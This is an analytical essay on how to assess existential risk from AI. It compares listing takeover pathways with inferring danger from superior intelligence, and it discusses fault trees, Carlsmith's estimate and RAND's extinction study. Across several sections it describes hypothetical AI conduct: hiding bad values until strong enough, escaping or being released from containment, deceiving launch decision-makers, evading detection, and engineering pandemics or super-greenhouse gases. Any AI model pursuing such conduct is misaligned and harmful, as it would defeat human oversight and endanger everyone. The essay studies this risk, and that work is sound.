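# Listing takeover methods or reasoning from superior intelligence: how to assess existential risk from AI

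## What the two sides disagree about

People who study whether artificial intelligence could end humanity, or permanently take away its say over its own future, disagree about how to assess the risk. Some list concrete ways the disaster could happen and judge each one. Others infer the danger from broad properties of an AI system, above all that it is far more intelligent than people, without specifying what method it would use. Those who make lists tend to find this general argument evasive, while its defenders tend to consider the lists irrelevant.

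The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quoted a passage that comes close to explaining how, saying that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and to "acquire real power and resources". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

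Journalists wanted to know how AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* included the line "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?", and Brown (2026) covered the same subject for Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Coxon conceded that he needed to work on his answer. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote in a post that appears in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), although he did describe one on CNN, as i24NEWS reported. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that his warning was vague and gave the public and regulators nothing specific to act on. In 2023, a large group of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they met the same objection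 in The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, pressed the point hardest. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) granted for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, that they are superintelligent, and that nobody can unplug them. He argued that someone still has to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to the annihilation of the whole species, and said he had never seen anyone do it with sophistication.

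The warnings may frustrate listeners partly because the danger is hard to imagine. Mudd pointed out in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* that people can picture a mushroom cloud or a full morgue, but they hear about loss of control over a superintelligence in terms of probabilities and model behaviour. This difficulty doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

### Extinction and takeover

"Doom", the usual word in this debate, covers several outcomes, and which one is meant affects which method is useful. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, so billions of people could survive one. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not people die. The AI in most of these accounts is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals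 its makers and users did not intend, which it can do without being malicious or highly capable.

Superintelligence can mean an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, uses a more demanding definition: AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Anyone who accepts that such a system exists has already accepted that it is better than humanity at war, which leaves little to argue about who would win. If superintelligence means only superiority at mental tasks, the outcome stays open, because a system could reason better than anyone alive and still lack factories, money and allies.

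The September warnings described different outcomes. Hubinger wrote of AI killing everyone. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes a statement from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board. Without more robust alignment, he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and he said that "most people could die" if that happened.

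Listing pathways works better for assessing extinction risk than takeover risk. A pathway is a described sequence of events that leads from an AI system's actions to catastrophe. To cause extinction, some process has to reach every person, including those in the most remote places, so an analyst can check a proposed pathway against what biologists and geographers already know. An epidemiologist, for example, can say a good deal about whether a disease would spare anyone. Takeover is harder to check because it has no comparable physical requirement. It might happen through money, computer networks, law or dependence on AI, and no death count marks the point at which control has become lasting. It is also much less clear which experts could tell us that a society had permanently lost control of its institutions.

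An argument against extinction may not count against takeover. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers whether an AI that killed all humans might doom itself by losing people whose skills it could not yet replace. If so, early extinction looks less likely, but an AI that needs people has a motive to keep them alive and obedient. The post replies that winning the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills would be significantly harder than persuading a small, selected group. That reply does count against takeover.

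The argument from general features has the opposite problem. Superior ability may lead fairly directly to control, but getting from control to death requires a further premise about the AI's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares supply one in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think the AI will most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipe out humanity in the process. They also consider unlikely cases in which people survive, and judge most of those catastrophic too.

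### The two arguments in their strongest short forms

One side argues for assessing the risk from AI by listing the ways a catastrophe could happen, much as a parent childproofs a flat by going from room to room and dealing with each hazard. Any catastrophe has to happen by some sequence of physical events, so people who know about disease, weapons or power grids can describe the candidates and work out what each would require, and anyone who knows better can correct any step. If one candidate survives their scrutiny, the danger is real and they know where it lies. If one after another fails for reasons that would hold however clever the attacker was, they have grounds for confidence.

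The weakest step in arguing from a list of takeover methods is the inference from "none of these would work" to "nothing would work". It holds only if the list is complete, meaning that it leaves out no important pathway. A parent who has covered every socket, for example, may not have thought of the bookcase that could tip over.

The argument from general features resembles the reasoning of someone who goes to court alone against a large company's experienced lawyers. He can expect to lose without knowing which motion will defeat him, since he would prepare for that motion if he knew. MIRI builds the AI version in steps: AI ability will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and building such a system would therefore be lethally dangerous. The dispute over method concerns the last step. People overcome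 resistance by planning, research and persuasion, so a system far better than people at all three should find some route that works, quite possibly one that its victims never considered. As an older Gizmodo article roughly put it, one can predict how a process will end without predicting any of the steps in between. Defenders of the argument often illustrate this with a novice who faces a chess champion.

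This reasoning assumes that a way to win exists and that skill is enough to find it and carry it out. Good lawyers lose cases when the facts are against them, and a company that wins a lawsuit does not acquire everything the loser owns. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, makes the same objection in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* He argues that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily have the power to achieve its goals, and that people who assume it would are confusing intelligence with power.

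Much depends on what a missing scenario proves. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* separates arguments for specific scenarios from general evidence of risk, and includes the dearth of plausible, concrete scenarios among the general reasons for doubt. A failed search for scenarios is evidence of safety to the extent that the search would have succeeded if the danger were real. If experts looked hard for ways an attacker of human ability could destroy humanity and found none, they would have learned a good deal. But defenders of the general argument expect a search for ways a superintelligent attacker could do so to fail whether or not the danger is real. If they are right, its failure is only weak evidence of safety.

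Walsh calls this an "annoying catch-22". We would have to be superintelligent to predict what a superintelligence could do, and asking us to try is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. His annoyance is partly fair. If failing to find a workable takeover method can't weaken the claim, all its support has to come from the premises about ability and goals. Those premises then need to be correspondingly strong, though this doesn't make the claim false. Many people mix the two styles of argument. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar, relaying the researchers' fears in an interview on the public television station TPT, said that once AI systems start to improve themselves it is "very hard to predict what could happen", then went straight on to a scenario with drones and robots.

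### Unknown unknowns

Unknown unknowns are pathways or obstacles that the analyst has not thought of and so cannot list. The term covers unforeseen obstacles and defences as much as unforeseen attacks, though in arguments about AI people usually think of the attacks.

Walsh's example is the paperclip machine, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Walsh replies that it would need planning permission, that interest groups would go to court and that activists would block the bulldozers. He is partly joking, and an AI that had already taken over would hardly wait for a permit, but his serious point is that many obstacles stand between a plan and its result. The physicist and science-fiction writer Kaveh (2026) makes the same point at more length in *Why AI Won’t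 Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh observes that extinction scenarios tend to devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and then only two or three vague paragraphs to how humanity dies. Those paragraphs leave out how long it takes to haul material across the globe and how hard it is to prepare a worldwide operation without anyone noticing.

If Kaveh is right, the scenario writers overlooked a few large obstacles, so they have probably overlooked others that nobody has named yet. Defences can be just as hard to foresee. For example, a clerk might query an odd invoice, or a rival company's AI might detect the intrusion.

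We can't assume that unknown pathways to takeover and unknown obstacles cancel out. An attacker searches for pathways, and a more intelligent attacker will find more of them and foresee more of the obstacles, most of which don't adapt in response. But a plan has to get past every obstacle in its way, and a general obstacle, such as the need for electricity and spare parts, stands in the way of many plans. A failed attempt may also put people on their guard. Whether the attacker's advantages outweigh these difficulties probably depends on how capable the AI is, so two analysts who picture different AIs can each be right about the one they have in mind.

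### Four questions

The dispute often runs together four questions:

1. Is an existential catastrophe from AI possible?
2. Would an AI that tried to bring one about succeed?
3. How probable is such a catastrophe overall, including the chance that an AI would try?
4. Which defences should people build?

Listing pathways can show that catastrophe is possible, since one that survives expert scrutiny is enough, but it can rule catastrophe out only if the list is complete and every pathway on it fails. Arguing from AI's general features, such as superior intelligence, can make catastrophe plausible without identifying any pathway, though it will not persuade a reader who doubts that intelligence leads to power.

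Several writers have deliberately focused on the narrower question of whether an attempt would succeed. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, sets aside whether AI systems would ever want to disempower humanity. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and then considers what would happen. A team at the research organisation RAND likewise asked only whether AI could cause complete human extinction, as one of its members explained in Scientific American. Marcus also grants the motive for the sake of argument and asks the same question, but expects the opposite answer. One workable pathway is enough to show that an AI could succeed, but showing that it would succeed requires arguing that attempts generally succeed against people who fight back.

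The overall probability of catastrophe depends on several other estimates, so two people can agree on it and disagree about each of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person sees a 50% chance that people build superintelligence in the period she is considering, a 20% chance that it would then attempt a takeover, and a 90% chance that the attempt would succeed. These multiply to 9%. Someone else might say 90%, 90% and 11%, and also arrive at about 9%, though he expects AI to attempt a takeover and fail. The product also leaves out some cases, since AI Impacts lists scenarios in which no AI tries to take control: AI strengthens people with destructive aims, someone causes an accident with a weapon that AI made possible, or competition leads to an outcome nobody wanted.

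The public can learn little from a figure like Hubinger's 10% about which part of the story he finds likely. Published estimates range from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. Judging whether an AI would try to take over requires evidence about how training shapes its goals, which neither a list of pathways nor the AI's superior intelligence provides. MIRI therefore argues for that part of its case separately.

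Describing a pathway to takeover shows people what they could protect, which is the sort of help Forlini wanted from Coxon and did not get. Her complaint has less force against measures that would work whatever the pathway. Huamani reported that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Supporters can justify such a ban without a specific scenario, but because it would cost a great deal, they do need an estimate of how probable a takeover is, or at least a strong suspicion that one could happen. Narrower defences can be easier to justify. Better security for a power grid also keeps out ordinary criminals, so even someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible has reason to pay for it.

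## How a list of scenarios becomes a probability

Someone who has listed the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and estimated the chance of each, still has to combine those chances into one figure. The right way to combine them depends on how the events relate to one another. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with two kinds of diagram. A fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an event tree starts with a mishap and maps what might happen next.

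### Fault trees and event trees

An engineer might draw a fault tree for a hospital that loses all its power. She puts the blackout at the top and asks what would cause it. The mains supply and the backup generator would both have to fail, so she joins them with an AND gate. The generator would fail if either its engine didn't start or its fuel tank was empty, so she joins those with an OR gate. She keeps working down until she reaches events whose chances she can estimate, for example from maintenance records.

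Suppose the mains has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the engine a 5% chance of not starting when the staff need it, and the tank a 1% chance of being empty. If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their chances. An OR gate multiplies the chances that each event does not happen and subtracts the result from one. The chance that the generator fails is therefore 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6%, and the chance that the hospital loses power is 10% × 6%, or about 0.6%.

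An event tree gives the same answer by working forward from the mains failure. It branches on whether the engine starts, then on whether there is fuel. The engineer multiplies the chances along each branch and adds the results for the branches that end in a blackout.

The fault tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events just sufficient to cause the failure. If any one event in a set didn't happen, the others wouldn't be enough to cause it. The hospital has two minimal cut sets: mains failure with a dead engine, and mains failure with an empty tank. Mains failure appears in both, so a more reliable mains supply would protect against both, while checking the tank would protect against only the second.

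*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of both diagrams. *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (Lambert, 1975) presented a computer program that ranks events and cut sets by their importance to the failure. The program could work from relative failure data, so an engineer who knew only that one part failed ten times as often as another could still look for the weak points. That is encouraging for people who study AI, because few people trust the absolute numbers in that field.

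### Pathways that share a cause

Suppose an analyst has found three pathways from AI to existential catastrophe, with chances of 1%, 2% and 0.5% over some period. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995), or about 3.5%. Adding the three figures gives almost the same answer, because events this unlikely would rarely happen together.

But pathways to an AI catastrophe probably share causes. Suppose all three can happen only if a misaligned AI first escapes its developers' control, which has a 10% chance. If it escapes, the pathways have chances of 10%, 20% and 5%, so their overall chances are still 1%, 2% and 0.5%. The chance that at least one pathway succeeds after an escape is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95), or 31.6%. Multiplying by the 10% chance of escape gives an overall chance of about 3.2%.

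The shared cause barely changes the total, but it changes which defence works best. If the pathways are independent, blocking the most likely one still leaves a risk of about 1.5%, and people have to deal with the other two separately. If the pathways share a cause, preventing the escape blocks all three, because the escape is in every minimal cut set. An error in the analyst's estimate of the chance of escape also affects all three of her figures. If that chance is really 30%, each figure is too low by a factor of three, and the total is about 9.5%.

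Shared causes can distort an AND gate much more. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if whatever defeats one always defeats the other. A capable AI might defeat several safeguards at once. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model with valuable skills for creating malware, which probably also has valuable skills for evading detection. Most current risk models still assume independence, largely because accounting for correlations is so laborious. The number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten with five estimates to forty-five with ten estimates.

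### Multiplying the steps of one argument

People who argue about AI risk often disagree about whether a disaster would require several conditions together or only one of several. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls the first kind of model conjunctive and the second disjunctive. In a conjunctive model, the disaster can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, it is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

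Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for catastrophes in which an AI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent and gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. The tree is conjunctive at the top, meaning that this kind of catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. Three concern the AI's power: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, people build an AI that can start the process, and attempts to contain it fail. The other three concern what it does with that power: people fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

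Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure of the logic in places. One part of their tree covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself. They labelled the gate joining these measures "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether one successful measure would be enough or all four were necessary. If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, a figure invented here for illustration, the overall chance of failure would be about 6% if one success were enough and about 94% if all four had to work.

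A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned probabilities to the tree in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used it to compare Bostrom with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who shares his concern about superintelligence but is more optimistic. Bostrom thinks an AI could hide its real values until it was strong enough to strike, while Goertzel expects it to give itself away first, because keeping up a web of lies is hard. They also disagree about how hard it is to teach an AI human values, and whether an AI that starts with bad values might later adopt better ones. Baum and colleagues translated each man's position on these three questions into probabilities and, for convenience, set the other three conditions to 100%.

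| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% |
| The AI does not develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% |
| All three together | 51% | 10% |

When they weighted the arguments by their own view of each dispute, they got about 25%. They warned that this was probably too high, possibly by several orders of magnitude, because they had made the estimates quickly and had no justification for setting three conditions to 100%. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the real risk, but the table is more useful for finding where the two men disagree. On these figures, they differ most over whether people can give an AI safe goals, and much less over whether it could hide bad ones, at least where containment is concerned.

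The conditions can also affect one another. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement makes an AI easier to contain but may cut it off from the people whose values it needs to learn. Lowering the first number in the table might therefore raise the second.

The six conditions don't include any weapon or method of attack. "Containment fails" covers the whole question of how an AI would defeat humanity, and someone who believes that a superintelligence would find a way could assign that condition a high probability without saying how. Breaking an argument into steps is therefore different from enumeration, although both can use a fault tree. To enumerate, an analyst would have to list the ways containment could fail.

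### Adding alternative routes

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Kaj Sotala disagreed with critics who treat AI risk as a chain of events that must all occur. He argued that there are many possible pathways, any of which could be sufficient, so people who want to control AI have to deal with all of them. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he conceded that the critics were right to complain about very specific scenarios with "lots of burdensome details", since every added detail makes a story less likely. His remedy was to list alternatives at each stage.

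One stage in these scenarios is the AI becoming free to act. In the familiar story, it escapes from its developers. Sotala adds that they might release it deliberately, because of commercial pressure, criminal aims, ethical beliefs, desperation or misplaced confidence that it is safe. Or it might stay officially confined and give a company such good advice that no employee dares to overrule it. The AI doesn't need to be superintelligent, since exceptional skill at one dangerous thing, such as manipulating people, might be enough.

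A sceptic who gives an AI a 30% chance of escaping may be too reassured by that figure, because the AI could also become free to act through deliberate release or by gaining control through its advice. If those two routes also have a 30% chance each, and all three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%.

A takeover still requires the AI to have dangerous goals and enough ability to pursue them, whether it escapes or its owners release it. Combining the entries in Sotala's table into dozens of scenarios and adding up their probabilities as if the scenarios were independent would therefore greatly overstate the risk. Sotala also includes disasters that kill ten million people or more without ending humanity's control of its future, so a total for all his scenarios would be higher than the probability of an existential catastrophe.

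### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* appeared in draft in April 2021. He broke the case into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. People become able, at a reasonable cost, to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the world (65%).
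2. They have strong reasons to build and use such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage (65%).
5. This gets so far out of hand that nearly all of humanity loses power for good (40%).
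6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Raising only the two 40% estimates to 60% more than doubles the original figure, to almost 12%. The 65% estimate for the first premise also looks low now, because AI has advanced so quickly since 2021. Setting it to 100% and keeping the other original estimates gives about 8%.

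Like Barrett and Baum, Carlsmith names no method of takeover. His fifth premise covers every way AI systems might permanently disempower humanity, and he bases his 40% estimate for it on reasons for thinking that people would or would not be able to correct the problem in time.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In November 2021, Soares commented on the report that he thought Carlsmith's answer was far too low. One of his objections, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, concerns the format. Someone splits an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and treats the small result as a finding about the world, when it comes largely from the number of stages.

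People hesitate to assign a probability as high as 98% to a claim about the future, so every extra stage lowers the product, even a stage nobody seriously doubts. They may also forget to estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if AI systems are already seeking power on a scale that does enormous damage, the safeguards meant to prevent this have failed. An estimate of the next stage should therefore allow for the remaining safeguards being weaker than they look today. The event might also happen in a way that skips a stage. Alex Lawsen, writing on the Alignment Forum, likewise thinks some pathways may not fit neatly into forecasts such as Carlsmith's.

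Multiplying six stages at 80% each gives an overall probability of 26%, while six at 95% give 74%. Hardly anyone can tell whether a claim about AI several decades from now should be assigned 80% or 95%, yet the difference is enough to make the event likely instead of unlikely.

Pessimists can make the same mistake, and anyone who distrusts Carlsmith's multiplication should be just as wary of theirs. According to the EA Forum, a later essay by Soares models the risk disjunctively, with several conditions that could each cause the catastrophe, so humanity survives only if it avoids all of them. If there are six conditions and humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding each, it has a 26% chance of surviving.

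The usual reply to Soares is that refusing to break a claim into steps hides the weak ones. A person who says catastrophe is 80% likely, without breaking the claim down, may be relying on a step he has never examined. To reach 80% using Carlsmith's list, he has to give every premise a high probability, and other people can ask him to defend each one. Baum and colleagues make a similar case for fault trees in general. They think it is often easier to concentrate on one part at a time, and that detailed models tend to give more reliable estimates, although too much detail can overwhelm the people making them.

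Practical experience gives each side some support. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) found that small steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would do most good. But they warn that any list of routes will miss some, whereas an expert who judges a whole stage can draw on a general sense of how such attempts turn out, including by routes she couldn't name. Different experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, so that their combined estimate describes no coherent scenario. The team therefore stops splitting a step when choosing its parts would add more error than the split removes.

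The fallacy is a reason to check a product, perhaps by estimating the whole event separately and comparing the two answers, but it doesn't show that the product is too low. Baum and colleagues thought theirs was too high because they had treated three uncertain conditions as certain.

### Quantitative risk modelling since 2025

Carlsmith made his estimates alone. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, are trying to make this sort of exercise repeatable. They define risk as the product of how often someone or something sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results. So far they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks in which people use AI.

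They start with types of attacker, target and attack, which in their example produce 560 combinations. They narrow these to a representative set, using past incidents, plausibility and the ways in which AI might help. Then they split each scenario into steps and ask experts to estimate the chance of success at each step, first without AI and then with AI systems of increasing ability. The experts give ranges, then discuss and revise them. A computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges and combines them through AND and OR gates, which produces a spread of possible totals.

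In one check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. This is a good sign, but the check involved one expert in a field with plenty of past attacks to learn from, and nobody has comparable experience of AI takeovers.

Murray and colleagues describe their method as "designed to exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios", but they say they modelled only selected scenarios and favoured kinds that have been common in the past. They gave up some breadth because credible estimates required so much detail. Risk modellers can add a "leak" term to a gate to represent causes they have left out. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they had not included every possible path.

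Leaving out unusual attacks may be reasonable in a forecast of cybercrime over the next twelve months, but it is much harder to justify for loss of control, where the unusual cases are the ones that worry people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models a sudden loss of control in three steps: a superintelligent AI exists, it makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity goes extinct. Chin puts most of the preventive measures before the first step, such as halting development when AI systems come close to dangerous levels of automated research. He thinks this is why discussions of sudden loss of control tend to spend less effort on concrete scenarios. People who expect a superintelligence to win any conflict with humans have little reason to work out how it would win.

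Jackson and colleagues, who brought twenty-two experts together for a workshop on these methods, acknowledge gaps in them. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. This works reasonably well for a machine with known parts, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings. If the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of the possibilities, the total may be too low, and workshop participants suggested that many current methods may produce only lower bounds. An alarming lower bound can justify action, but the risk may still be large when the lower bound is small.

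Most of the models also describe one fixed attack against one fixed set of defences, whereas real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. A sequence of probabilities set in advance cannot represent an AI that changes its plan whenever a step fails.

Testing the results is harder still. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but these catastrophes have never happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might give very different figures for the total damage but both show that one safeguard would reduce it more than another, which may be all that someone choosing between safeguards needs to know.

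## Testing whether any extinction scenario can be described

Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI without naming a way it could kill anyone. Three researchers at RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, instead examined particular ways of killing everyone and looked for physical limits that would make each one fail. Their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity".

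Vermeer and his colleagues based the hypothesis on how adaptable, numerous and widely scattered people are, as he explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a Scientific American article published the same day as the report. A disaster that destroyed society but left some people alive would not count as extinction. They doubted that the usual forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, were much use to policymakers.

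### What RAND found

The team chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries. The explosions could not reach everybody, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, but this is weaker evidence, because a smaller event might still be enough to kill every human. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, warns that the subject involves deep uncertainty and methodological problems.

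RAND also considered how AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, or AI could deceive the people who make those decisions or gain control of the weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

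The result for pathogens was less clear. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even at 99.9999%, about 8,000 would survive. He still believes a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI would have to find a way to reach them. By then it might no longer be running, because the people who maintain its power supply and computers would be dying too. Vermeer and his coauthors could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

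They expected ordinary climate change to leave survivors, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

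RAND assessed the three threats separately but acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them. It also pointed out that the survivors of one catastrophe would be less able to withstand the next, even a natural one. The finding that nuclear war alone would leave survivors therefore doesn't show that those survivors would be safe.

### Whether the climate finding refutes the hypothesis

RAND could not have proved its hypothesis by showing that all three methods fail, because a fourth might work, but one sound scenario would refute it. Three failures would still have been some evidence for the hypothesis, especially if they shared a cause that also applied to other methods, as the dispersal of humanity seems to. But only one of the three clearly failed, and RAND chose them because people already worry about them, while a superintelligence might favor different ones.

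The climate finding weakens the hypothesis more than an ordinary exception would, because it undermines the reason for believing the hypothesis. Living far from cities protects people from bombs, and isolation can protect them from disease, but neither helps if the whole planet becomes too hot. If RAND's figures are right, a physical means of killing everyone exists, and our protection is that other people would probably notice the preparations and stop them.

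The report stops short of calling this a refutation, partly because it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". This doubt is relevant to how much AI adds to the danger, since some of the risk would exist anyway if people could heat the planet without AI. But it is no reason to think that an AI couldn't do it. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all the abilities he thinks it would need, perhaps unintentionally. Together with a method that would physically work, this provides at least the outline of a scenario.

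RAND has not shown how an AI could do this without being detected or stopped. People make hundreds of megatons of plastic openly, in factories all over the world, for customers who want it. An AI would have to organise production on a similar scale while evading international monitoring, and keep going if anyone tried to stop it. The size of the operation is a good reason to doubt that this is feasible.

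Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what "conclusively" means. If it requires proof that an AI would succeed, the climate scenario falls short. But so would almost any scenario about a system that nobody has built, so failing to refute the hypothesis would be weak evidence that people are safe. A more useful reading requires only a method that would physically work and an AI that could plausibly carry it out. On that reading, the climate finding comes close to refuting the hypothesis, and the remaining doubt is whether people would detect and stop the AI. That probably depends on how capable the AI is, so RAND's method ends up relying on the kind of judgement about superior intelligence that it was meant to avoid.

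Readers of Vermeer's article might not realise that the climate result might disprove the hypothesis, because he describes both without saying so. He concludes that killing everyone would be "very hard", though not completely out of the question, and says that pandemics and nuclear war are more real to him than AI doom. He is less sceptical than the report about pathogens, though. He calls them a plausible extinction threat, while the report says only that its authors could not rule them out.

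Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development. He says this would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, and that they shouldn't give those up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". But to weigh the benefits against the danger, he needs some idea of how likely the danger is, which his team's method doesn't provide. The method better supports his other recommendations to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance. Each addresses a threat the team examined and would be useful even if AI never tried to harm anyone. He also supports research on AI safety, partly because it would reduce less serious but more certain harms.

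### The four capabilities

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction:

1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. In a fault tree, they would be inputs to an AND gate, so people could prevent extinction by reliably denying an AI any one of them.

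The first requirement, that extinction be an objective, depends heavily on which threats RAND chose. Nobody would secretly produce hundreds of megatons of a dangerous gas by accident, so it is reasonable to think the climate scenario requires someone to want extinction. But an AI that killed people as a side effect of using up the Earth's resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would not need that objective. RAND didn't examine that pathway, so its list of requirements can't rule it out.

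The second and third requirements overlap. An AI that is persuasive enough may not need to control a factory, because it can get the people who run the factory to do what it wants. The fourth may matter only near the end, since an AI that still depends on its human maintainers could keep them alive until it has replaced them. A system that lacks some of these abilities today might use the ones it has to acquire the rest. An analyst who estimated the four probabilities separately and multiplied them could greatly underestimate the risk.

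### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, published a reply the following month. It objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. In its view, RAND's researchers were trying to predict what something much more intelligent than themselves would do. Yudkowsky uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for the same difficulty, that we cannot imagine all the strategies open to such an agent.

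The Observatory also argued that RAND's test was too strict, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. It gave the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about nine million. An AI might likewise win control by showing that resistance was hopeless, and could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction if it wanted to.

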